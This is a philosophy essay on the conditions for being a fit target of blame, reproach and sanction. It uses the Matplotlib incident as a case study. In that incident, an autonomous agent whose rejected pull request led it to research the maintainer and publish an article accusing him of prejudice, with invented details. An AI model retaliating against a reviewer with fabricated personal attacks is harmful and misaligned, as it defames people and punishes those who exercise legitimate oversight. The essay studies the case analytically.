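# What makes an agent a fit target of blame, reproach or sanction

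## What blame, reproach and sanction are

Blame is a negative response to an agent for a wrong, a bad attitude or a bad character. People may feel it, express it or act on it, so silent resentment and an angry letter can both be blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) divides the philosophy of blame into two questions: which reactions count as blame, and when they are appropriate. Philosophers long treated the second question mainly as part of the debate on free will. More recent work also asks what an agent must be like for blame to make sense at all. A fit target is an agent of the kind that people can properly blame, whether or not it has done wrong. Normal adults are fit targets and infants are not. Philosophers disagree about older children, psychopaths, companies and, more recently, AI systems that act with little supervision.

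### The Matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the change stands behind it. In February 2026, an artificial agent using the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a change. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets language models act on a computer and across the internet. In its blog post *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent reported that the change cut the running time of one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request under the project's rule. He had also set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

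The agent then searched the web for material on Shambaugh and published an article about him. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and the wish to protect a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologized. All of this happened within 59 hours of continuous activity. In a passage that the blogger DeepakNess quotes, the agent promised to do better about reading project policies. It continued to submit code to other projects.

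Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator denied ordering the article or reading it in advance, and said the only correction afterwards was "you should act more professional". The operator also released SOUL.md, the text file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and it is unclear who wrote some of the lines. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

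Suppose the most likely of these is what happened. Resenting the agent would mean taking its article as a show of contempt. The words are contemptuous, but if no attitude lies behind them, resentment seems odd, as it would be towards a recorded announcement. Shambaugh found the anger of such agents "funny, almost endearing", and thought that "the appropriate emotional response is terror". Terror, unlike resentment, doesn't involve blame, since people can also feel it at a flood.

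Rebuking the agent looks more apt, since it could read a rebuke and reply. Shambaugh did rebuke it in the discussion under the rejected change, where he called the article a wholly inappropriate response and explained what a contributor with a complaint should do instead. Although he addressed the agent, he said he wrote mostly to instruct future agents that would come across the page.

A ban would raise fewer puzzles. Shambaugh told the agent that its personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off because the situation was new. Projects block spam without asking what the spam program is like inside, and they could block this agent on the same grounds. It is harder to see how retraining would work here, because the operator switched between models from several companies, and retraining one would not have changed the others. The closest option was to rewrite SOUL.md.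 That would be a sensible repair, but it sounds strange to say that the agent deserved it.

### Blame, reproach, sanction and retraining

People also say that a storm is to blame for a ruined harbour, or a cat for a broken vase, meaning that it caused the damage. Causal blame is not enough for blame of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect, and who may not be at fault. Causal blame also remains when blame of the agent ends, since someone who forgives a friend still thinks that the friend did it.

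The attack on Shambaugh had several causes, including the models, the personality file, the operator's inattention and software that allowed publication without review. An investigator could work out how much each contributed without deciding whether the agent is a fit target. Shambaugh thought that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for what it does, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. Even a complete list of causes would not settle whether the deployer should answer for the harm.

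Reproach is blame expressed to its target. People often blame without reproaching, as when they resent a relative in silence, complain about a colleague to someone else, or blame Nero for the burning of Rome. A sanction is a burden or restriction that someone imposes on an agent because of what it did. It need not involve blame, as when a library fines a borrower for a late book and nobody thinks worse of them. Sanctions differ from precautions because they respond to what the agent did. If Matplotlib's maintainers had banned MJ Rathbun for the attack, the ban would have been a sanction, but a ban on all AI agents to save reviewers' time would not have been, even though MJ Rathbun would have lost the same access.

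Retraining means changing an artificial agent's dispositions by further training. A reproach works through its target's understanding, while retraining alters the system whether or not it could follow an explanation of why. This distinction is less sharp for an agent like MJ Rathbun than for people. Such an agent starts each session afresh and relies on text files as its memory, so if it copied a rebuke into those files, the rebuke would alter its later conduct in much the same way as an edit by the operator.

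### Four meanings of "appropriate"

Calling any of these responses appropriate can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame deliberately uses "appropriate" as an umbrella term for blame that is fitting, warranted, permissible, required or effective, but arguments about unusual targets require more precise terms.

A response is *fitting* if it presents its object correctly. Fear, for example, presents something as dangerous, so it is fitting if the thing is dangerous. Several philosophers treat resentment the same way but disagree about what it presents. Some think it presents a person as having shown too little good will, while others think it also presents the person as having been able to show more. A response is *deserved*, in the sense philosophers call basic desert, if the wrongdoer ought to undergo it simply for having knowingly done wrong, regardless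 of any good it does. In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues that the deepest disagreement among theories of responsibility is over the place of deserved harm.

A response is *permissible all things considered* if one may go ahead with it after weighing everything relevant, including the strength of the evidence, the proportion between blame and offence, and whether the wrongdoer is already reproaching herself. A response is *useful* if it has good effects. In 1930, Moritz Schlick tried to base responsibility on usefulness alone. He held that asking who is responsible means asking where reward or punishment will work as a motive. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at the individual who did wrong, for what she has done, whereas a concern with good results extends to anyone the response might influence.

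Blame can be fitting, deserved, permissible or useful without being all four. For example, a hospital pharmacist skips a check because he wants to get home, and a patient receives the wrong dose. She recovers, and she resents him. Her resentment is fitting, since he cared too little about her safety. She may nevertheless believe that nobody ever deserves to suffer, and so deny that he deserves the pain of a rebuke. Suppose she is wrong and he does deserve it. He has since had a breakdown, and his doctors think that harsh words could put his life at risk, so rebuking him now would be impermissible even though he deserves it. He has also retired, so a rebuke would not improve his future work. Publicly reprimanding someone would make the remaining staff more careful, and if the hospital never identified the culprit, reprimanding an innocent colleague would have the same effect. That would be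 useful, but not fitting, deserved or permissible.

Gideon Rosen would not separate the first two verdicts so cleanly, because he holds that resentment contains the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. If he is right, resentment of the pharmacist cannot be fitting unless suffering is deserved, and the patient's position is unstable. This dispute about what blame consists of matters in practice for artificial agents, because an agent must meet a higher standard to be a fit target if blame includes desert. Whether blame is useful or permissible depends much less on the dispute. Shambaugh's rebuke may have been worth writing if later agents read it and behave better, even if MJ Rathbun was never a fit target.

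Standing to blame is a person's eligibility to blame someone for something. A person may lack it because they are hypocritical, complicit or meddling. Whether they have standing does not determine whether the target is blameworthy. For example, a habitual liar may have no standing to reproach another liar, even though the other liar did wrong.

### Strawson on resentment, excuses and exemptions

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson began with a dispute over determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The "optimists" justified punishment and condemnation on the grounds that they regulate behaviour effectively. The "pessimists" replied that this was the wrong sort of basis, and that justified blame needs a freedom that determinism rules out.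 People can administer punishment with a certain detachment, so Strawson suggested looking first at the reactive attitudes, the feelings of people who deal with one another directly, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt.

In Strawson's best-known example, someone steps on my hand. If he does it by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it in contempt, but only in the second case will I feel a certain kind of resentment. The difference is in what later writers call quality of will, which is the regard, indifference or hostility towards others that a person's conduct shows. On Strawson's account, resentment rests on a demand for some degree of goodwill. People also make this demand on behalf of others, and feel indignation when it isn't met. They accept it as a demand on themselves too, and feel guilt when they fail to meet it.

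Strawson then asked what makes resentment give way, and found two groups of pleas. The first includes "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". These pleas show that the injury did not come from ill will, but the person remains as open to resentment for anything else he does. The second group includes "He's only a child". Someone who says this is asking the injured party to see the agent differently and to suspend the demand for goodwill altogether. Gary Watson later gave the two groups their usual names, excuses and exemptions.

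An exemption removes an agent from the class of fit targets, while an excuse clears a fit target of blame on one occasion. A fit target is blameworthy only if it meets the conditions for blame for a particular act or attitude. Most adults are fit targets but are blameworthy for relatively little of what they do. An exemption can also be temporary. Strawson grouped "He wasn't himself", said of someone under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, with "He's only a child" because both suspend the usual attitudes, though the first does so only for the time of the act.

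Some responses to MJ Rathbun excused it, while others denied that it was the sort of thing that needs excuses. Saying that it did not know the task was for beginners offers an excuse, which would cover submitting the code but hardly the article. It also implies that the agent is the sort of thing that needs excuses. A commenter on Shambaugh's follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened* (2026), instead wrote that there is "NO ONE THERE". Shambaugh had already called a similar point, that these agents are merely computers playing characters, true but irrelevant, because a householder does not care whether the burglar is a career criminal or someone trying out the life. He is right about the danger, but the comparison does not help with blame, because novice and hardened burglars are both fit targets and the objector doubts that the agent is one at all.

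The two groups of pleas rest on Strawson's contrast between the participant attitude and the objective attitude. Taking the participant attitude means dealing with someone as a party to a relationship, exposed to resentment and gratitude. Taking the objective attitude means seeing them as a case for policy or treatment, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson wrote that if you regard a person in a wholly objective way, you "can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason" with them.

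Strawson thought that people sometimes take the objective attitude to normal adults as well as to exempt agents. They do so with normal adults for relief from the strains of involvement or out of curiosity, but cannot keep it up for long. He also thought that the objective and participant attitudes do not wholly exclude each other, and Shambaugh's conduct mixes them. Shambaugh told the agent that he would extend it grace and hoped for the same in return, as one might tell the other party to a dispute. Terror, and a message written to shape the behaviour of future systems, fit the objective attitude.

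Strawson argued that determinism would supply neither kind of plea, because it would not imply that everyone who does harm acts in ignorance or that everyone is abnormal. He also thought people were incapable of giving up the reactive attitudes because of a theory. Paul Russell has replied that determinism might reveal a relevant incapacity in normal people too.

A different criticism matters more for new kinds of agent. On Watson's reading of Strawson, whether people are responsible depends on the practice of holding them responsible. Critics object that a community's practice would then be beyond criticism. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, so some readers were already treating a machine as a party to a quarrel. If people's habits of response settled whether it was one, enough such readers could make it one. Strawson has a better answer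 than Watson's reading allows, because he tied exemption to incapacity for ordinary relationships, and people can be mistaken about who has that incapacity. Wallace accepts that facts about responsibility depend on the practice, but adds that people can correct the practice by its own standard of fairness.

### Three senses of responsibility

Philosophers after Strawson found agents who seem open to some forms of blame but not others. Strawson had written as if agents were either inside the practice of blame or outside it. Watson (1996) distinguished two senses of responsibility: attributability, in which an act reflects on the agent who did it, and accountability, in which the agent is open to anger, demands or sanctions. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued for a third sense, answerability, in which others can ask an agent for its reasons.

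Shoemaker developed the scheme in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Matthew Talbert (2016) reviews the book and explains what each sense assesses and what it requires.

| Sense | What it assesses | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, contempt | Cares or commitments of its own |
| Answerability | Judgement | Approval, disapproval | The ability to see the reasons for acting otherwise as reasons |
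| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | The ability to take up another's point of view or feel what they feel |

Suppose a psychopath tells a grieving colleague that her mother's death was no loss. He is cruel by settled character and can't see her grief as any reason to keep quiet. Contempt for his cruelty is fitting. But it makes little sense to ask why he spoke when he could have stayed silent, or to demand that he feel what he has done. The remark is attributable to him, but he is neither answerable nor accountable for it.

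If the man could instead compare the reasons for speaking with the reasons for silence, but his capacity for empathy were badly impaired, he would be answerable. Disapproval of his judgement would fit, but anger that demands fellow feeling from him would not. If he had a mild intellectual disability, and judged poorly what to say but felt another's hurt when he saw it, he would be accountable without being answerable. Criticism of his judgement would be out of place, but it might be appropriate to demand that he feel the hurt he had caused.

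Angela Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, because to blame someone is always, at least implicitly, to demand a justification from them. On her view, accountability is answerability in cases where the agent has violated an obligation to others, and attributability alone is not a form of responsibility.

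Smith and Shoemaker disagree most sharply about a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker says that her care reflects on who she is but isn't based on any reasons she could offer. Smith replies that the mother would presumably feel no such care if she had given her son up at birth, so her attachment responds to their shared history, and that history is a reason. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement rationally. Even on her view, it is useful to ask separately about an agent's character, judgement and regard for others, because evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

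The Matplotlib agent's article about Shambaugh matched the instruction in SOUL.md not to stand down. This is some evidence of a character, but the operator could have replaced that character in a minute by editing the file. The agent gave reasons in its posts, but we cannot tell from the posts alone whether it acted for those reasons. Its apology read like one from an accountable agent, but the article stayed online afterward.

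## Blame as judgement or anger, and when it is fair

Strawson wrote at length about resentment but said little about blame itself. Later philosophers have had to decide whether blaming someone is a judgement about them, an emotion towards them, or a mixture. The answer affects who can be a fit target. A judgement only has to be true, whereas anger tends to lead to snubs, rebukes and worse, which may be unfair to someone who could never have understood what others expected.

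### Judging that someone did wrong

J. J. C. Smart (1961) distinguished blame from dispraise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that to dispraise someone is to grade them low, much as a shopper judges one apple worse than another. A teacher who admits in a reference that a young philosopher writes badly dispraises the student without blaming them. Blame adds that the person is responsible for the fault. Pamela Hieronymi, in *The Force and Fairness of Blame* (2004), takes Smart to mean by this that threats, promises or punishment can influence the fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* raises a difficulty for accounts that justify blame by its effects. If someone reacts badly to criticism and flattery works better, such accounts no longer justify blaming him, although he seems no less at fault.

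Michael Zimmerman says that to blame someone is to judge that there is a "debit" in his ledger and that his moral standing has fallen (quoted in Coates and Tognazzini, *The Contours of Blame*). Gary Watson complained that such theories turn blamers into "moral clerks", who could record faults without caring about them.

Hieronymi also thinks that blame is more than record-keeping. A bad chess move comes from the player's own reasoning, and when someone criticises it, she should defend it or learn from it. But if she insults her opponent, she needs not only to avoid doing so again but also to apologise or make some other gesture of goodwill, because she has shown disregard for him. People care about relationships in which each recognises the other's regard, and judging that the other person bears ill will immediately changes such a relationship. Hieronymi concludes that this judgement carries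 much of blame's force, even without anger or punishment.

The main problem for judgement views is that people can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. Neal Tognazzini, in *Blame as a Volitional Activity*, imagines two people who commit an armed robbery together. One may believe the other showed ill will and did wrong, yet think no worse of him, and may even admire how well he did it. Forgiveness raises the same problem. A customer who has forgiven a carpenter for warping a table top can still say it was the carpenter's fault.

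Hieronymi has a partial answer, because she thinks resentment involves a set of judgements, including about the seriousness of the disregard and the standing of the victim. The robber may recognise that his accomplice was callous towards the cashier without thinking the cashier matters much, which would explain why he doesn't resent it.

The judgement view has more difficulty explaining blame that persists after the judgement has gone. In *The Emotion Account of Blame*, Leonhard Menges describes two housemates, Alice and Barbara. Alice promises to buy bread, but a car crash blocks the only road to the bakery until it closes. Barbara passes the traffic jam, sees Alice in it and understands that Alice isn't at fault. At home, Barbara blames her anyway and greets her with an angry remark. If blame were a judgement, Barbara would be holding two judgements that she knows to conflict, and people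 usually give one up when they notice this. Her blame looks more like fear, since someone can stay afraid of a dog for years while firmly believing that it is harmless. Her irritation is directed at Alice and is about the bread, which counts against a possible reply from defenders of the judgement view, that she is only irritated.

### Anger, with and without feeling

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace identifies blame with resentment, indignation or, in one's own case, guilt. John Martin Fischer (1996), reviewing the book, explains that this list is deliberately shorter than Strawson's. Wallace thinks these three emotions belong together because each arises from the belief that someone has violated a moral obligation. One can hold a person responsible just by believing that these emotions would be appropriate, but to blame the person, one has to feel one of them.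 The admiring robber feels none, so he doesn't blame his accomplice.

Shoemaker and Menges hold that anger in general is central to blame. Menges distinguishes an episode of anger, which lasts minutes or hours, from an angry stance, which can last for years. During an episode, the angry person typically feels hot and tense and has an urge to act aggressively. They also see the target of their anger as having attacked, threatened or interfered with something they value. A stance is a settled tendency to have such episodes, to see the other person unfavourably and to penalise them in small ways. If Barbara had this stance towards Alice, she might treat Alice's messy desk as further proof that Alice is unreliable, and stop doing Alice's dishes.

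George Sher objects that people blame the Roman emperor Nero without feeling anything about him. He points out that nobody has the emotional resources to be hostile to every scoundrel they blame. Wallace replies that someone who feels nothing judges Nero blameworthy but does not blame him. Menges's distinction allows a less drastic reply, since a reader may have an angry stance towards Nero that shows itself only when she thinks hard about his victims.

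This still excludes people who could never become angry with Nero, which Tognazzini finds odd. He thinks badly of Henry VIII and would say he blames him, but he isn't going to get worked up about him. Menges accepts the exclusion and argues that blame is aggressive, which explains why people dislike being blamed and why philosophers worry about whether blame is fair. Ordinary usage probably doesn't settle the matter, but Menges is right that the worry about fairness is mostly about anger.

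Sher's own theory lies in between. He thinks that to blame someone is to believe they acted wrongly and to wish they hadn't, where the wish comes from a general commitment to morality. This belief and wish explain why blamers tend to get angry, reprimand people and seek apologies, though they need not do any of these. The theory fits the robber, who doesn't wish the robbery undone, and it fits people who blame Nero calmly. Angela Smith objects that a criminal's mother may believe her son did wrong and wish he hadn't, yet not blame him.

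### Wallace's argument from fairness

Wallace uses his account of blame to work out who can be a fit target. Hieronymi and Fischer both discuss the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Holding someone to a moral demand exposes them to something like a sanction, because resentment and indignation naturally lead to avoidance, reproach and denunciation.
2. It is unfair to expose people to sanctions for violating a demand if they lack the general power to grasp the reasons for it and to act on them.
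3. An agent is morally responsible only if it is fair to hold that agent responsible.
4. A fit target therefore needs the power to grasp moral reasons and to control its conduct by them.

Small children make the claim about unfairness plausible. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, David Brink and Dana Nelkin suggest that it might be unfair to blame a small child for failing to break up a fight between her siblings. Wallace calls the abilities such a child lacks powers of reflective self-control, and he holds that agents without them are exempt. On his account, someone with an excuse, such as not knowing or being pushed, may have these powers, but the excuse shows that they never chose to violate the demand.

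The word "general" matters because Wallace wants to show that determinism doesn't exempt everyone. A pianist still has the ability to play when there is no piano in the room. In the same way, a person may have the power to follow moral reasons even if earlier events made it certain that she would ignore them today.

Fischer doubts that having the power is enough. Suppose someone electronically implants a new value in a man's brain, along with a brief disinclination to reflect on it, and he does wrong as a result. Wallace would exempt him temporarily if the implant disabled his powers. Fischer answers that the implant could leave them intact and change only what the man has to reason with. The man would then choose badly, yet he doesn't seem responsible. Fischer concludes that the history of an action matters too. His objection bears on any agent whose values someone else can rewrite, as MJ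 Rathbun's operator could by editing SOUL.md.

### Can a true judgement be unfair?

Hieronymi questions whether blame's effects could make it unfair. She describes a coworker whose upbringing has left her ruthlessly competitive and insensitive. The coworker belittles and manipulates people, and at present she cannot treat them with proper regard. It hurts her that others find her selfish, but she can't turn that hurt into consideration for them. If you judge that she has shown disregard for a colleague, Wallace's argument suggests that your judgement is unfair to her, because she couldn't have done better.

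Hieronymi replies that judging is answering a question, in this case whether the coworker showed disregard. The pain your answer causes her has no bearing on whether it is correct. You can keep quiet, avoid thinking about her or try to forget what she did, but you can't revise your judgement for the sake of fairness while the evidence stays the same. A judgement can still be unfair if the evidence behind it is faulty, as when a loan officer expects an applicant to default because of a stereotype.

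Someone might accept all this and still think it unfair that the coworker suffers. Hieronymi tests this idea by imagining a harmless pill that erases chosen memories. If you had accidentally learned someone's private business, you might have a duty to take it. She finds it implausible that you would have a duty to forget the coworker's open contempt for other people. The coworker's upbringing may be unfair, as may the circumstances that made someone unreliable, but people don't wrong an unreliable person by distrusting her. Hieronymi extends this conclusion to resentment, which she takes to involve judgements about the wrong and the people concerned.

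Hieronymi's argument is convincing for judgements, but it leaves much of Wallace's case unrefuted. She accepts that a demand addressed to someone who can't understand or meet it may be unfair as well as pointless. The coworker's colleagues may therefore be right to think ill of her and still have good reason not to berate or shun her. So an agent could be a fit target of silent blame but not of reproach or sanction.

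Anger is less clear. The bakery case suggests that anger can be separated from judgement, so we can imagine a second pill that would calm your anger at the coworker but leave your memory intact. The idea that you should take this pill is much less strange. An angry stance also includes actions, such as nursing a grievance or refusing small favours, and questions of fairness apply to these in the ordinary way. Erin Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* (2013) supports a view of this kind, on which fairness limits blame even for real wrongdoing and helps to determine when compassion should temper it. Compassion could soften the colleagues' anger without changing their minds about what the coworker did.

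Wallace's condition might also be needed for resentment to be accurate. If resenting someone involves seeing her as able to have done better, then resenting the coworker is a mistake about her, whether or not it is unfair. Hieronymi doubts that ordinary resentment involves this. She does think it involves seeing the wrongdoer's will as important, which is why people don't fully resent children. This helps explain Brink and Nelkin's observation that we might judge that a small child acts with ill will and still not blame the child. But it brings back Wallace's question, because we need to know what an agent must be able to do for its ill will to be important. The ability to understand why other people matter is a strong candidate, since contempt from someone who has never had that ability is arguably less of an insult.

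### Does anyone deserve blame?

Hieronymi suggests that the coworker deserves the force of an accurate judgement. Many philosophers mean something stronger by desert. Douglas Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, explains it by comparing two worlds in which a person suffers equally but deserves to suffer in only one. Other things being equal, the world in which she deserves it is better, even if her suffering brings no further benefit. An airline may merit a five-star rating in a weaker sense, since the rating is good only because it helps customers.

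Portmore builds this idea into his account of blame. On his view, someone who blames another person feels disapproval or disappointment, and it seems to them that the person deserves the unpleasantness of guilt, regret or remorse for violating a legitimate demand. Something can seem true to a person who doesn't believe it, so his account can allow for Barbara's anger about the bread. But such blame is accurate only if people sometimes do deserve to feel bad.

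Derk Pereboom doubts that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, simply for having knowingly done wrong. His best-known argument concerns a man called Plum, who kills someone for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons his way to the murder. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life. In a third, his community's strict training made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every version he acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that the manipulated Plum doesn't deserve blame, and he finds no difference between successive versions that could make Plum deserve it.

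Plum would be no more blameworthy if his decision happened by chance, because an agent has no more control over a random event than over a determined one. Pereboom allows that people would have enough control to be blameworthy if they could cause their decisions without earlier events settling the outcome, but he thinks physics gives us little reason to believe they can.

Wallace's account implies that Plum is responsible in any version in which he keeps his powers of reflective self-control, even if neuroscientists gave him his motives. That is hard to accept when the neuroscientists are manipulating him during the murder. Fischer's emphasis on history allows a different answer, but he needs to explain why ordinary causes leave Plum in control when manipulation doesn't. John Gardner, in *Why Blame?*, dismisses the demand for "contracausal freedom" as a philosophers' fantasy. This doesn't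 answer Pereboom, whose argument starts from a reaction to manipulation that most people share.

If Pereboom is right, many forms of blame can still be appropriate. Plum may still have shown ill will, and we can still wish he hadn't, feel sad or disappointed about him, and lock him up to protect others. Pereboom also defends a kind of blame as protest that involves no retributive emotions. But resentment that presents Plum as deserving to suffer would be inaccurate, as would blame of the kind Portmore describes. Anger as Menges describes it is an intermediate case. It can correctly represent Plum as having attacked something we value, but the urge to retaliate would need some other justification, such as deterrence.

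### What a target needs

Smart's test is the easiest to pass, since it requires only that threats, promises or punishment can change how the target behaves. Many dogs would pass it. Zimmerman requires conduct that reflects on the target's moral standing, so a dog that steals food is presumably not a fit target. Sher requires that the target can make decisions in response to moral reasons, since the blamer wishes it had decided differently.

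For Hieronymi, a fit target of blame must have a will that can show regard or disregard for others, and a place in relationships where this matters. The target need not be able to improve. Menges's requirements are less clear. His description of anger doesn't by itself distinguish fit targets from animals such as wasps, which can also threaten something we value. He leaves open whether the anger involved in blame must also represent its target as having an objectionable attitude. If it must, the target has to be capable of such an attitude.

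Wallace requires the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. Portmore requires a capacity for guilt, regret or remorse, and accepts that babies are not fit targets because they lack it. An artificial agent that understood moral reasons and could act on them, but was unable to feel anything, would meet Wallace's condition and fail Portmore's.

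## Blame as a message to the wrongdoer

Many philosophers think the theories so far leave out the wrongdoer, because they locate blame in the mind of the person who blames. They argue that a woman who resents a friend's lie is also calling on the friend to answer for it, even if she says nothing. If they are right, a fit target must be able to understand the message and respond to it properly. Philosophers call the proper response uptake, and they usually take it to include admitting fault, feeling guilt and making amends.

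### Moral address

The idea that blame is a message to the wrongdoer began as an attempt to fill a gap in Strawson's account. Strawson had said that people suspend resentment towards small children, but had explained little about why. In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Gary Watson started from the view that regarding people as responsible means being ready to treat them in certain ways. He proposed that resentment communicates a demand for reasonable regard, and that it makes no sense to address a demand to someone who can't understand it. A toddler who bites his sister may well mean to hurt her, but on Watson's account he is exempt because he can't yet grasp what others would be demanding of him.

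Watson knew that people often keep resentment to themselves, so he called it an "incipient" form of communication. He later wrote that resentment is meant for expression "in some elusive sense". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this sense has still not been made clear.

Stephen Darwall gave a fuller account of the demand in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. If you wince, he might move because he sees that your pain is bad, without relying on your authority. You might instead tell him to get off, as the person whose foot it is. Darwall calls the reason you then give him second-personal, because it depends on your authority to make the demand and his accountability to you. Someone else could make the same demand as a representative of the moral community, and according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Darwall ties moral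 obligation in general to standing demands from that community. He thinks resentment is an implicit demand of this kind. The resentful person wants the wrongdoer to acknowledge the injury and take responsibility for it, perhaps by paying compensation, and is not seeking revenge. A fit target must therefore be able to recognise another person's authority, which takes more than noticing her pain.

David Shoemaker set a higher standard in his 2007 article *Moral Address, Moral Responsibility, and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*. He agreed that resentment is a demand, but thought it also invites the wrongdoer to feel what the injured person feels, as she feels it. A man who got off your foot and apologised correctly, with no sense of what it had been like for you, would have met the demand without accepting the invitation. Shoemaker therefore required the target of resentment to be capable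 of what he called identifying empathy.

### McKenna's conversation

Michael McKenna built a detailed theory on these ideas in his 2012 book *Conversation and Responsibility*. *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (McKenna 2019) summarises the theory and applies it to desert. McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation with three stages, which he calls moral contribution, moral address and moral account.

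In McKenna's example, two friends, Daphne and Leslie, meet for coffee, and Leslie makes what Daphne takes to be a racist remark about Hispanics. McKenna thinks that acts like this have a meaning, much as sentences do, and that the meaning depends on the quality of will behind them. Leslie's remark can mean contempt even if it never occurred to her that she was revealing anything about herself. On his view, the remark is like the opening contribution to a conversation.

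Daphne replies with indignation by going to lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs and not inviting Leslie. Leaving someone out of a lunch usually means nothing, but here it conveys indignation because Daphne and Leslie normally eat together and because of what Leslie said. McKenna treats open behaviour like this, directed at the wrongdoer, as the central case of blame, and thinks we understand private resentment by reference to it.

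Leslie can now give an account of herself. She might offer an excuse, such as that she picked up the word from a television programme and did not know it was an insult. She might offer a justification, such as that she was quoting her landlord because she wanted Daphne's help in reporting him. Either plea would show that the remark did not have the meaning Daphne found in it. Or Leslie might accept that it did, and apologise. She could also be defiant, which McKenna counts as a reply too.

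On this theory, a fit target of blame must also be able to hold others responsible. Leslie can't appreciate what her remark conveys unless she understands how other people could take it, and McKenna argues that this understanding requires the ability to hold people responsible herself. Similarly, someone who couldn't follow other people's replies would be a poor speaker as well as a poor listener.

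*Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder* presents the objection that someone could have these skills without being responsible. It describes Sandra, who picks up a foreign language without lessons. She uses many whole sentences in the right places and corrects her own mistakes, but she doesn't know which part of "Is the train on time?" refers to the train. Her moral counterpart would handle accusations and apologies smoothly without fully understanding them. The paper also claims that some autistic people are real examples, which is much more contentious, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim. McKenna could answer that Sandra is not a competent speaker, since she would be lost as soon as a conversation required a new sentence. This answers Sandra's case but leaves open whether a more flexible performance would be enough, a question that becomes pressing with AI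 systems.

### Deserving a reply

McKenna also uses the comparison with conversation to explain how someone can deserve blame. Blame can fit a particular wrong more closely than punishment does, in the way that a good reply fits what came before it. A judge might give the same five-year prison sentence to a robber, a rapist or a corrupt banker. Daphne's lunch with their Hispanic friend answers Leslie's remark, but it would make little sense as an answer to a late repayment.

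McKenna concedes that a fitting reply may still need a further justification, because blame harms the wrongdoer in three ways. She loses some of her normal social life, has to answer to others when she would rather get on with her own affairs, and suffers emotionally. Daphne's reply is intelligible, but that doesn't justify imposing these harms on Leslie. McKenna therefore appeals to desert, arguing that when someone is blameworthy, it is good that she suffers these limited harms, and not only because of the results. This gives other people a reason to blame her, though not a duty. He stresses that blame, unlike punishment, need not involve any intention to harm, and that its harms have an upper limit.

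Derk Pereboom replies that such harms are good only for what they bring about, just as the pain of a vaccination may be necessary for health but is no part of being healthy. McKenna answers that grief hurts, yet a person who lost her mother and felt nothing would have a poorer life. Dana Nelkin's objection to McKenna's view suggests a response, that the love is good here and not the pain that comes with it. McKenna denies that one can separate them, because the pain is part of how someone goes on loving a person who has died.

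That is plausible for grief, but it helps with blame only when the wrongdoer already cares. Leslie's hurt at missing lunch may express her attachment to her friends. If she is indifferent to them, losing their company shows nothing good about her. McKenna could still point to Daphne's commitment to morality, or to the aim of repairing their relationship. These explain why it is good that Daphne objects, but less clearly why it is good that Leslie suffers. Yet an indifferent wrongdoer seems to deserve blame at least as much as one who cares.

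### Fricker on the point of blame

Miranda Fricker (2014), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, also starts from an exchange between two people. She doubts that a definition of blame would tell us much, because people blame themselves, their friends, strangers and governments, in fury or with no feeling at all, and these cases have little in common except that someone finds fault. So she describes a basic form of blame and tries to explain the other forms as growing out of it.

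For Fricker, the basic form of blame is communicative blame, in which a wronged person lets the wrongdoer know, with feeling, that he is at fault. Suppose you come home from a weekend away and discover that your neighbours, who had promised to look after your dog, never walked him. You might shout at them, tell them sadly that they let you down, or stop speaking to them. Fricker argues that the point of all these responses is to make the neighbours feel remorse, a pained understanding of the wrong they did. Merely informing them of their fault wouldn't achieve this, and neither would making them feel bad for some other reason, since they might be sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants. You needn't have remorse in mind while you shout, because it is the point of this kind of act, as alerting someone to danger is the point of a warning.

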